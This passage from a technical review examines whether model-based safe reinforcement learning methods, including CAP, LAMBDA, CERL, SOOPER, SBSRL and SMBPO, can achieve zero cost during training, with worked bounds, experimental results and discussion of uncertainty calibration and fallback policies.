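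These results describe the worst case among problems with positive slack. They don't apply when the slack is exactly zero, so they don't prove that zero cost is impossible to learn. Some problems with a small limit are also much easier than the worst case. In the clean-test calculation, reducing the limit from 25 to 2 raised the number of episodes about 12.5-fold, the same factor by which the limit fell. Under the 1/ζ² rule, the number would have risen about 156-fold. The increase is smaller in the clean test because a policy that never incurs cost has no randomness in its cost to average out.

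### Avoiding unsafe states needs no slack

An agent doesn't need slack if it learns which states and actions to avoid altogether. Planners that keep a robot inside a known safe set work this way, as do the methods of Castellano and colleagues.

The simplest case in *Learning to Act Safely* is a row of slot machines, some of which can cause damage. If the standard is zero damage, a single damaging play proves that a machine is unsafe. The agent then never plays that machine again, and it never discards a safe machine by mistake. The agent needs 100 plays on average to identify a machine that causes damage on 1% of plays.

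If the standard instead tolerates damage on up to 1% of plays, one damaging play doesn't show that a machine fails it. The agent has to play the machine often enough to tell an acceptable damage rate from an unacceptable one, and the method requires a gap between the two rates. With a gap of 0.1 percentage points and a 5% risk of discarding a good machine, the bound on the expected number of plays needed to detect a bad one is about 55,000. Zero is the easier standard here because the agent only has to detect damage, not estimate how often it happens.

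Castellano and colleagues extend the method to environments with a finite number of states. The agent begins by presuming that every action in every state is safe. It then samples them and marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action already has a mark. The marks spread backwards from the damage, much as PROCO's values do from a violation. If every possible transition has a probability of at least ρ, the expected number of samples before the agent has found all the unsafe actions is at most

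$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1)$$

where L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it can cause. For 100 states, four actions, ρ = 0.001 and L = 5, the bound is about 14 million samples. The researchers admit that it is loose, but it contains no slack, no discount factor and no target accuracy.

The agent causes harm during training because it can identify an unsafe slot machine only by playing it until the machine does damage. Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events are unavoidable while the agent learns. An agent that doesn't know the minimum probability ρ will eventually find every unsafe action in a finite environment, but it can't tell when it has found them all.

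#### Zero violation is not always zero cost

Papers on constrained learning often claim "zero violation", which can be much weaker than zero cost. In the work of Vaswani's and Liu's teams, it means that the expected cost doesn't exceed the limit. A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode therefore has zero violation if the limit is 25. Liu, Li and Yang's definition of the problem excludes a limit of zero.

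Even a guarantee that holds with probability one may allow some harm. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, an agent can go left, which earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability 5/6 each time. This policy also does 5 units of damage on average, but it exceeds 5 units in a third of episodes and 20 units in about 2%. If the limit is zero, both constraints require the agent never to go left.

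These methods are hard to combine with a neural world model because they depend on knowing exactly which transitions are possible. A network that predicts a bell curve over next states gives every outcome some probability, including unsafe ones, so every action would count as unsafe. Its designers could ignore outcomes below a cutoff of, say, 0.1%, but they would then be assuming that the network gives every real hazard at least that probability. If a particular hazard is missing from the training data, the network may well give it a probability below the cutoff.

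## Can pessimistic cost estimates close the gap?

An agent may be able to tell where its model's predictions are likely to be wrong, even though it can't tell exactly which ones are. A pessimistic agent uses this information by adding a penalty to the model's cost estimate for each action, and the penalty grows with uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts zero cost for two corridors, and the robot has driven down one of them a thousand times and the other twice. The agent adds a small penalty to the cost of the familiar corridor and a large one to the cost of the other. It uses the unfamiliar corridor only if the penalty fits within the cost limit.

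Pessimistic cost estimates work fairly well in simulation when the cost limit is positive. When the limit is near zero, the extra cost added for uncertainty uses it up. That extra cost also protects the robot only if the agent's uncertainty is high wherever the model misses a hazard.

### How an agent estimates its uncertainty

If the environment has few enough states, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Halving the error in an estimated probability takes about four times as many tries. Counting does not work with camera images, because a robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

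With neural networks, the usual measure is disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, as in WAKER. Suppose five networks predict how far from a vase the robot will stop. If their predictions lie between 48 and 52 cm, the agent treats the outcome as known. If they lie between 5 and 90 cm, it doesn't. (PROCO's worst-case update also relies on an ensemble.)

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over possible models and update it as data arrive. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives more weight to models that fit the data. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the agent samples models from an approximation. Smaller problems can use Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new situation with recorded ones. Their predictions become more uncertain as the new situation gets further from the recorded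 ones.

Under some assumptions about the environment, uncertainty estimates based on counts or Gaussian processes can be proven to bound the model's real error. There is no such proof for ensemble disagreement, which tends to be larger where the model is less accurate, so its reliability has to be tested empirically.

### CAP's inflated cost

The conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the clearest worked-out version of the idea. It builds on the cost simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between real and predicted cost by summing the model's errors along the predicted path. If the agent knew an upper bound on each error, it could add these bounds to the predicted cost and be sure not to underestimate the real total.

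Let u(s,a) be at least as large as the total variation distance between the model and reality for action a in state s, and let $V_{\max}$ be the largest possible future cost. CAP replaces the predicted cost of each step with

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma V_{\max}\,u(s,a)$$

and requires the discounted sum of these inflated costs to stay within the limit b. Any policy that passes this test in the model also stays within the limit in the real environment.

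For an environment with S states and A actions, Ma and colleagues give a value of u that is large enough everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4SA}{\delta}}$$

where n(s,a) is the number of times the data contain action a in state s. To cover every policy that the agent computes over K training episodes, one replaces 4SA with 4KSA. This is cheap, since it sits inside a logarithm. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, covering 30 episodes raises u by only 16%.

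The formula itself is expensive, however. For the same 64 states and four actions, the logarithm is about 9.93, so

$$u\approx\sqrt{\frac{79.4}{n}}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, $V_{\max}$ is 100. Each step then carries a charge of 99u, and the discounted charges add up to 9,900u. These are the numbers of visits needed to keep the total charge within a given amount, if the agent has tried every pair of state and action equally often:

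| Total charge for uncertainty | Visits per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12 million |
| 2 | 1.9 billion |
| 1 | 7.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 780 billion |
| 0 | no finite number |

In a world the size of a chessboard, with 256 state-action pairs, reducing the total pessimism penalty to 1 takes about two trillion samples. Even then, the penalty would use up the whole limit for a robot with a cost limit of 1, so the robot could only follow plans with a predicted cost of zero.

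The last row follows from the formula, but Ma and colleagues don't claim it. They say only that the penalty can be so large that the problem has no solution. When the cost limit is zero, the problem never has a solution. For any finite n, u is positive, and the predicted cost can't be negative, so every step of every policy has a positive inflated cost, even if the robot stands still. The constraint then requires a sum of positive numbers to be at most zero. More data make the penalty smaller but never remove it, and the same applies to any method that adds a positive penalty to every step.

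To avoid this, the agent would need a way to treat its uncertainty as exactly zero. Castellano and colleagues use a known minimum probability, which lets the agent rule an outcome out altogether after enough tries without seeing it. Rounding small cost estimates down to zero would also work, but someone has to decide how much risk to ignore.

### What CAP does in practice

Ma and colleagues don't use the theorem's penalty in their experiments. In the gridworld they use κ/√n, where κ is an adjustable weight, and after each episode they update κ from the real cost:

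$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big)$$

Here α is a step size. κ rises if the robot went over the limit, which makes the agent more cautious, and falls if the robot stayed below it, which lets the agent seek more reward. The search for a starting value begins at κ = 10 and halves κ until at least one policy satisfies the constraint.

This gives up the guarantee, because the penalty is no longer guaranteed to exceed the model's error. The controller can also raise κ only after real cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of zero, this happens only after an accident, and κ, like λ, can never decrease afterward. Because κ is a single number, a fall down a staircase makes the agent more cautious about everything uncertain, including things unrelated to stairs.

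#### The gridworld

The first test used 100 random gridworlds of 8 by 8 squares. The agent moves in four directions, and on one move in five it slips and goes in a random direction. Each of 30 rounds added 500 samples to the data and produced a new policy. The cost limit was 0.1, apparently an average per step. Ma and colleagues counted a violation whenever a policy's cost was over the limit:

| Penalty weight κ | Violations per gridworld | Average reward |
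|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pessimism) | 10.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Adjusted from observed cost | 0 | 0.49 |

This is an impressive result for the controller. CAP had no violations in any of the 100 gridworlds and gave up hardly any reward. (The count seems to leave out the start of training. In the appendix, Ma and colleagues explain CAP's unusually high reward in the first round by saying that its policy may break the limit there.)

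The paper also presents the result as support for the theorem, but this is less convincing. By the end, the agent had 15,000 samples for 256 pairs, or about 59 visits each on average. The theorem's u would then be about 1.16, which is uninformative as a bound because total variation distance can't exceed 1. In the same notation, the theorem's κ would be 8.9, at least 89 times the largest fixed value in the table. The gridworlds show that a much smaller, tuned penalty can be enough in practice when the cost limit is positive.

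#### Running and racing

For larger environments, CAP needs a different measure of uncertainty, and neither of the two that Ma and colleagues used bounds the chance of harm. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, they used the largest amount of random noise that any network in an ensemble predicted. With camera images, they used the ensemble's disagreement, multiplied by a large constant to bring it to a similar scale.

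On HalfCheetah, CAP went over the speed limit in 1.7 of 100 training episodes on average, compared with 80 for the same planner without a penalty. With κ fixed at 1, the planner had no violations but earned a quarter less reward.

Car-Racing is the more relevant test here, because its cost limit was zero. Any episode in which a wheel skids counts as a violation. The agents trained for 200,000 steps, or about 200 episodes:

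| Penalty weight κ | Reward | Final cost per episode | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pessimism) | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adjusted from observed cost | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

Pessimism reduced the final cost by 96% and still let the car drive. But the car skidded in nearly half of its training episodes, and at the end of training it still skidded for about 0.4 steps per episode. Raising κ from 1 to 10 did not change the final cost and removed most of the remaining reward. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in which the safety filter that failed least often also frequently left a robot arm stalled. SafeDreamer, which does not penalize uncertainty, later reached an average cost of 0.04 on Car-Racing in its own setup, so the rest of the agent may matter at least as much as the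 penalty.

CAP can find plans in Car-Racing at a cost limit of zero, even with a positive penalty, because of how it predicts costs that are either 0 or 1. The network outputs a score, which is above zero when the predicted chance of a skid is over 50%. CAP adds the penalty to this score, then counts a cost of 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it isn't. For example, a score of −4 corresponds to a skid chance of about 2%. A penalty of 3 leaves the cost of that step at 0, while a penalty of 5 raises it to 1.

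Plans can therefore have an inflated cost of exactly zero, but only because CAP rounds risk down, and the theorem doesn't cover the version with rounding. If the penalty is close to zero, even a step with a 40% chance of a skid is assigned zero cost.

### Taking the worst of several models

Instead of adding a charge, an agent can compute the cost of a policy under several plausible models and use the highest result. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, did this with LAMBDA, the agent that SafeDreamer's designers later used for comparison. LAMBDA is pessimistic about cost but optimistic about reward:

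$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le b$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of models that the data leave plausible. The optimism encourages the agent to try behaviour that might earn a lot, and the pessimism is supposed to keep those experiments safe.

LAMBDA approximates $\mathcal P$ by sampling five models at every update. It records how the network's weights move during training, fits a bell curve to them and draws new weights from the curve, which takes less memory than training five separate networks. It then runs the same policy from the same starting state in each model and keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which may come from different models.

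Taking the highest of five cost estimates is a mild form of pessimism. If the estimates are normally distributed, the highest is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Unlike CAP's penalty, it can be exactly zero, when all five sampled models predict zero cost, so a cost limit of zero can be met, at least in principle. Safety then depends on whether the sampled models include the hazard. If a tenth of the plausible models include it, a draw of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one of them, and repeated draws at later updates will eventually contain one. If none of the plausible models include it, more draws will not help. As and colleagues simply assume that the true model is in the set of plausible models.

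As and colleagues tested LAMBDA from camera images on six Safety Gym tasks with the usual cost limit of 25. After one or two million steps, it was the only agent to meet the limit on all six, although the model-free agents had trained for at least ten million. It failed to learn the Push task, which they attribute to how little of the scene the robot can see. A version that averaged the five samples instead of taking the highest was less safe and earned less reward. This suggests the method works, but the change removed both the optimism and the pessimism, so we don't know how much each contributed.

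A limit of 25 is lenient, though. When the PIGDreamer paper retested LAMBDA with a limit of 2, LAMBDA exceeded it. Even with the limit of 25, LAMBDA met it only at the end of training, and its cost during training was similar to that of the model-free agents.

#### CERL's barrier

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, tried to fix the problem of cost during training. Their agent, CERL, also uses the highest cost estimate among several models, this time from an ensemble. The main difference is how it enforces the limit. LAMBDA raises its penalty after the estimated cost has gone over. CERL uses a logarithmic barrier, which pushes back before that happens:

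$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(b-J_c^{\text{worst}}(\pi)\big)$$

The constant η sets the strength of the barrier. The price of one more unit of cost is η divided by the remaining room. With a limit of 25, a worst-case cost of 20 gives a price of η/5. At 24 the price is η, and at 24.9 it is 10η. The optimiser also takes smaller steps near the limit so as not to jump over it. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, but in a maximisation that would reward getting close to the limit.)

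As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, in five runs of five million steps. They report that it stayed within the cost limit of 25 throughout, whereas LAMBDA and CPO, a standard model-free algorithm, took about 1.5 million steps to come within the limit. CERL therefore avoided roughly 1,500 episodes of excessive cost, though LAMBDA ended up with slightly more reward on the Goal task. The curves show the median of the five runs, so one or two bad runs might not be visible. As and colleagues credit the improvement to both better uncertainty estimates and the new optimiser, but the comparison with LAMBDA doesn't separate their effects.

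The paper also states that the barrier's guarantee rests on assumptions that are nearly impossible to meet in practice, including a safe starting policy and smooth dynamics. The method breaks down when the cost limit b is zero, because the remaining room, b − J_c, is then zero or negative for every policy and its logarithm is undefined.

#### Newer methods

Two successors from 2026 come from the same group at ETH Zurich. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which introduced SOOPER, goes back to a charge like CAP's. The charge is proportional to the model's uncertainty about the next state, measured in the units of the state. For the proof to hold, the weight on it has to be at least

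$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

for costs of at most 1, where d is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence bounds and σ is the size of the random disturbance. Take four variables in metres, β = 2, a disturbance of 1 cm and γ = 0.99. The weight is then 59,400 per metre, so a tenth of a millimetre of uncertainty adds about 6 to the cost of a step that can't really cost more than 1.

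A smaller disturbance makes the penalty larger because, when there is little randomness, two slightly different predictions barely overlap and their total variation distance is close to its maximum.

SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of future cost, and a cautious policy takes over unless the sum is below the limit. It stayed within the limit on all its simulated tasks, but those limits were all positive. With a limit of zero, the sum could never be below the limit, so the cautious policy would always be in control and the agent would never use what it had learned.

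*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* is closer to LAMBDA. Its agent, SBSRL, requires the policy to stay within the limit in every sampled model, and subtracts a safety margin from the limit in case none of the samples is quite right:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le b-\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt d\,T^2}{\sigma}\qquad\text{for every sample } f^m$$

Here T is the length of an episode, and ζ is how closely the best sample has to match reality. In an episode of 1,000 steps, with the same four variables and 1 cm of disturbance, keeping the margin at 1 requires a sample that is right to within five nanometres everywhere. The number of samples needed to find such a sample grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method's designers accept that the bound is a worst case and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

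The SBSRL experiments provide the clearest evidence that pessimism about the model reduces harm. On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its cost limit in every training episode, while a similar agent that applied the limit only to the average prediction exceeded it on both tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, SBSRL again stayed safe while improving on its starting policy, and the agent without pessimism had higher collision costs. However, the car experiment had only three runs, and all the cost limits were above zero, so staying within them did not require zero cost.

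### Does the uncertainty estimate bound the error?

All of these guarantees require the real error to be no larger than the stated uncertainty. SOOPER and SBSRL can prove this for Gaussian processes under their assumptions, but both use ensembles for larger problems and can't prove it for those.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a world model with an ensemble of five prediction networks on recordings of a four-legged robot. The model's designers use the networks' disagreement as a penalty on reward. Singh found that this disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error over 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect match.

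However, the ensemble underestimated the size of its errors. If it were calibrated, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% were. If the errors follow a bell curve, the stated uncertainty was about 17 times too small.

Part of the problem was easy to fix. At every step, the released code gives all five networks their average prediction as the next input, so their differences can't build up as the real error does. When Singh let each network continue from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33%, still less than half of what it should be. A more fundamental cause is that the five networks share most of their layers, so they can disagree only about information those layers retain. If the shared layers lack information about a vase, all five networks will confidently predict a clear path.

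(Predicted noise, which CAP used for HalfCheetah, can be worse. In the code that Singh examined, the training loss is smallest when each network predicts no noise at all, and the predictions shrink accordingly.)

Disagreement also seems to rank errors well only near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error when the actions came from the policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. The predicted futures also drifted towards situations in the training data when the real ones did not. If all the networks drift the same way, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. This would be most dangerous for an agent that searches for unusual plans, because those are the plans for which it needs disagreement to signal errors.

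#### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Even an accurate measure of uncertainty may predict harm poorly. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner ranked routes by their final distance from the goal plus a weighted risk term. With no risk term, the robot crashed in 26% of 200 episodes. With ensemble disagreement as the risk term, it crashed in 30% at a low weight and 34% at a high one. A risk term based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut the rate to 1%.

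Wang's explanation is that the model was not uncertain in the same places where the robot crashed. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. Avoiding uncertainty pushed the robot towards predictable routes, some of which ran through narrow gaps close to obstacles.

The increase may partly be luck. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference of eight percentage points would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang also used disagreement instead of a predicted cost, whereas CAP adds disagreement to a predicted cost. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against using uncertainty as the only sign of danger, but a weaker argument against pessimism in general. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which is the case for most robots.

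#### Can recalibration fix the estimate?

If a model's stated uncertainty is too small, researchers can correct it by holding back some recordings, checking how often the real outcome falls within the stated range, and widening the range until it contains the outcome as often as claimed. Malik and colleagues applied this method to learned models of the environment in 2019, and the SOOPER paper mentions it as a way to make its central assumption hold in practice.

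Singh tried a simple version, with a separate stretch factor for each number of steps ahead. Fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, it restored the right coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so ordinary errors were about as common as stated, but large ones were still too common. This might be good enough for an agent with a limit of 25, but not for one that aims at zero, because rare large errors are the ones that lead to collisions the model didn't predict. On recordings the model hadn't seen in training, the evidence was mixed even for ordinary errors. Singh's results come from a single robot with one way of walking, and Singh didn't train a policy on the corrected estimates.

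Stretching the uncertainty estimate also doesn't help when the estimate is zero. In the hidden trap example, five networks trained on the record of 1,000 steps without a fall may all predict that the platform is safe. Their disagreement is then zero, and multiplying it by 17 leaves it at zero. The held-back recordings contain no falls either, so the estimate would pass its calibration test.

CAP's penalty, which is based on visit counts, would account for the trap. If the platform belonged to a world with 64 states and four actions, 1,000 visits would give u ≈ 0.28, well above the model's actual error of 0.001. But the resulting penalty would be about 2,800, while the worst possible policy has a cost of only 100. The agent would be right to distrust its model, but it could not distinguish standing on the platform from jumping into the trap.

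## Can conservative planning and fallback policies close the gap?

An uncertainty penalty that adds to the predicted cost of every step can never meet a cost limit of zero, even far from any hazard. A conservative planner instead uses the model's error bounds to work out every position the robot could end up in, and accepts a plan only if all of those positions are safe. If the robot has enough room around it, the predicted cost is then exactly zero even though the model is imperfect. Otherwise, the robot has to use a fallback policy already believed to be safe, or refuse the task.

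### Planning with error bounds

Suppose a robot is about to drive along a wall, and the path that its model predicts stays 30 cm away from it. Each prediction may be wrong by up to 2 cm, and any existing error grows by 10% per step. After k steps, the robot's distance from its predicted position is at most

$$e_k=1.1\,e_{k-1}+0.02=0.2\,(1.1^k-1)\ \text{metres}$$

The planner therefore keeps track of a growing circle of possible positions instead of a single point:

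| Steps ahead | Largest possible error | Clear of a wall 30 cm away? | Clear of a wall 10 cm away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | yes | yes |
| 4 | 9 cm | yes | yes |
| 5 | 12 cm | yes | no |
| 9 | 27 cm | yes | no |
| 10 | 32 cm | no | no |

The circle stays clear of the wall for nine steps but not for ten. A nine-step plan must also end in a state where the fallback policy is safe, because otherwise the robot might be moving too fast on the ninth step to avoid whatever comes next. If the fallback is to brake and stopping takes four steps, the robot can plan up to five steps of driving followed by four of braking. Once it has stopped, its position no longer changes, so the error stops growing and the predicted cost stays at zero.

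The robot carries out only the first step, measures its position, which shrinks the circle back to a point, and plans again. If it can't find another acceptable plan, it carries out the rest of the old one and stops, so it never depends on finding a new plan in time. As long as the bounds are correct, its real cost is zero too. CAP's theoretical penalty, by contrast, would rule out the same drive under a cost limit of zero even if the wall were 30 metres away.

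The condition on how a plan ends also addresses a weakness of the constrained cross-entropy planner, which did not account for anything after the last step of its plan. If nothing else in the room moves, a robot that has stopped in a safe place stays safe. But the obstacles in the Button task move, so the fallback would have to avoid them, and braking might not be enough.

Now suppose the robot reaches a passage with 10 cm to spare on each side. The shortest useful plan is one step of driving and four of braking, and by the fifth step the error could be 12 cm. The robot has to refuse to enter, even though its model predicts a clear path down the middle and is probably right. It might get through by going slower, because if it could stop in three steps, a four-step plan would fit. But with less than about 4 cm to spare, not even one step of driving and one of braking would fit, so the robot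 would have to refuse at any speed unless driving slowly also made the model more accurate.

The 2 cm also has to cover random disturbances such as a slipping wheel. If these follow a bell curve, no circle contains every possible position, so the planner can't guarantee strictly zero cost.

### The classical guarantees

The first safety proofs for learned models in continuous environments date from about 2017. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) used a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. If the function falls at every step from anywhere inside one of its contours, under every outcome that the error bounds allow, a robot that starts inside that contour can never leave, so the region inside is a safe set. The method starts with a policy that is safe in a small region and enlarges the region as new data tighten the bounds.

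Torsten Koller and colleagues (2018) used planning with a backup policy, as in the example of the wall. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* summarises the drawbacks of this approach and Berkenkamp's. Berkenkamp's method requires someone to reset the system by hand at every time step, and it divides the state space into a grid. With six state variables and 100 divisions of each, the grid would have a trillion cells. Koller's method does not guarantee that the robot will end up doing its task well. It also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and a robot that acts 60 times a second has about 17 milliseconds for each.

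These guarantees share three assumptions. The agent starts with a policy that is already safe, the dynamics are regular, and the model is calibrated. "Regular" means more than smooth, since the proofs need a known number B that limits how complicated the unknown dynamics can be. In the version that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses for Gaussian processes, the true outcome f lies within

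$$|\mu_n(s,a)-f(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state, action and episode at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here μ is the model's prediction, σ is its stated uncertainty, and B is one of the terms in β. If someone sets B too low, the bounds come out too narrow and the proof no longer applies, possibly without any sign of trouble in the data. Even with the right B, choosing δ = 5% leaves a chance of up to one in 20 that the bounds are wrong somewhere, and a conservative planner may go exactly there.

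### Training a policy to avoid infeasible states

An agent can also learn to avoid infeasible states without a separate fallback. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) train a policy this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, using an algorithm called SMBPO. An engineer has to list the unsafe states, such as a walking robot having fallen over, but not the infeasible ones. The algorithm treats each unsafe state as a trap where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −C per step.

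The penalty has to be large enough that no reward on the way to an accident can make up for it. Thomas and colleagues assume that every infeasible state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the robot does. For a car heading towards a pedestrian, H* is roughly the time it takes to stop. A doomed robot can then earn at most the highest reward for H* steps before the penalties begin, while a safe robot earns at least the lowest reward for ever. Comparing the two totals gives

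$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if accidents follow within 10 steps, 1.7 if they follow within 100, and about 151 if they can take 500. A slow leak that eventually disables a car's brakes therefore requires a much larger penalty than an imminent collision with a wall.

A finite penalty is enough here because Thomas and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, in which an action either leads to a violation or doesn't. This excludes the actions with a one-in-a-million chance of harm that made a limit of zero a problem. They sketch an extension to random dynamics, but it doesn't seem to work as written. They call an action irrecoverable if it eventually leads to harm with probability at least p, and assume that such an action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. A suitable penalty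 then exists only if qγ^H exceeds p, but they also state that q can't exceed p.

For a learned model, the proof uses a set of possible next states and assumes that it always contains the true one, the same strict kind of calibration that PROCO's proof requires. The policy evaluates each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action is good enough by that standard, the policy's choice is safe. Far from the data, the set may have to be so wide that no action qualifies, in which case the theorem gives no safety guarantee.

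The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested is less conservative than the one in the proof. It averages over an ensemble of models instead of taking the worst case, because the worst case appeared to make the agent too conservative to explore. It also starts by collecting data with random actions, which gives it no protection against early falls.

They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots (Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid), counting a violation whenever the robot fell over or, for Cheetah, its head touched the ground. SMBPO earned similar or higher reward than several model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their total violations during training. It also had fewer violations than the same model-based algorithm without the penalty. The violation curves, averaged over five runs, show a large reduction, but the paper gives no exact counts. Raising the penalty, C, by hand reduced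 violations further but slowed learning.

### Handing control to a fallback in time

SOOPER, the agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, hands control to its fallback when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the limit. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the learned policy's proposed action and then switches to the fallback for good, so the sum is

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,Q_c^{\text{fallback}}(s_t,a_t)$$

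Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and discounting makes no difference. If the pessimistic follow-up cost of a short cut is 5, the total would be 9, so the robot may take it. If the follow-up cost is 7, the total would be 11, so the fallback takes over. The robot therefore hands over control while the fallback can still finish within the limit.

The agent trains its policy on imagined rollouts that end as soon as the fallback would take over. At that point it receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. A policy that keeps triggering the fallback earns only this modest reward, so the agent learns to get more reward without triggering it. This method needs no Lagrange multiplier, because the policy simply maximises reward in an environment that includes the handover rule.

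The paper proves that, with calibrated bounds and the right penalty for uncertainty, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. It also bounds the total reward lost while learning, compared with the best permitted policy. Over N episodes, this bound grows roughly with √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. Ignoring that factor, the bound on average loss per episode is a tenth as large after 10,000 episodes as after 100. An agent that always used its fallback policy would have no guarantee that its average loss would shrink.

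SOOPER stayed within its limits in the simulated experiments, where it began with a policy trained under slightly wrong dynamics and continued under the correct ones. Each recorded cost was an average over 128 episodes unless the paper states otherwise, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit. SOOPER earned about as much reward as rival methods that also stayed within the limit, or more. It also learned to swing up a pendulum from small greyscale images without exceeding its limit, with a pretrained image encoder.

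On a real remote-controlled car driving past three tyres, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward over five repeated runs, while the average collision cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is better evidence than a simulated result because nobody had an exact model of the car, its delays and its sensors. It also suggests that relying on the fallback alone would give up about half the reward the final agent earned.

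None of this helps with a limit of zero, because the fallback would then always be in control. The proof about lost reward wouldn't apply either, since it assumes the best permitted policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The fallback may have zero cost, but that wouldn't be a result of anything SOOPER learned.

### Enlarging the safe set, and where that stops

An agent that refuses a task may be able to attempt it later. If the robot in front of the narrow passage first practises on the open floor, its model may become more accurate. Reducing the one-step error from 2 cm to 1.6 cm would cut the possible error after five steps from 12 cm to just under 10 cm. The plan would then fit, and the passage would become part of the safe set. Data from the passage itself could tighten the bounds further. The agent can gradually reach places that its first fallback policy would have avoided, without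 ever leaving the set it believes to be safe.

ActSafe (As et al., ICLR 2025) separates this process into two stages. It first explores within the safe set, ignoring reward, then does the task using what it has learned. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, ActSafe guarantees safety throughout and a near-optimal policy at the end, but it may do the task badly while it explores. The guarantee requires a search for the worst model within the error bounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that nobody can carry out this search exactly, so the practical version relies on approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

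SBSRL, the agent in that paper, looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet two conditions. The policy must stay within the tightened cost limit in every sampled model, and it must visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough for the data to be useful. The second condition has no effect if the highest-reward policy within the cost limit already meets it. If no policy within the cost limit would provide useful enough data, exploration ends and the agent keeps the best safe policy it can find.

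In a pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes purely on exploration. SBSRL's designers ran this comparison, and the task is simple, so it is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on harder robotics tasks. But it does illustrate the drawback of exploring first. Those early episodes serve mainly to improve the model, and on a real robot every episode takes time and someone has to reset the machine afterwards.

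The theorem behind SBSRL also shows where the safe set may stop growing. It compares the final policy only with policies that the agent could reach from its starting policies by continuous change, staying safe throughout. Suppose the starting policy safely passes a pillar on the left, while the best route safely passes it on the right. Gradually shifting the route from left to right would produce policies that drive into the pillar. The model may generalise well enough for the agent to find the right-hand route anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

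A stricter cost limit makes such gaps more likely because it rules out policies that would have connected one safe region to another. For example, a route that brushes the pillar for a few steps could connect two regions under a limit of 25, but not under a limit close to zero.

The safe set also stops growing when more data no longer reduce the error. If random wheel slip alone can move the robot by 1.7 cm per step, the five-step error can never fall below about 10.4 cm, so the passage with 10 cm to spare will always remain outside the safe set. The safe set also can't grow to include untested features such as the grate, unless an assumption lets the agent draw conclusions about them from data collected elsewhere.

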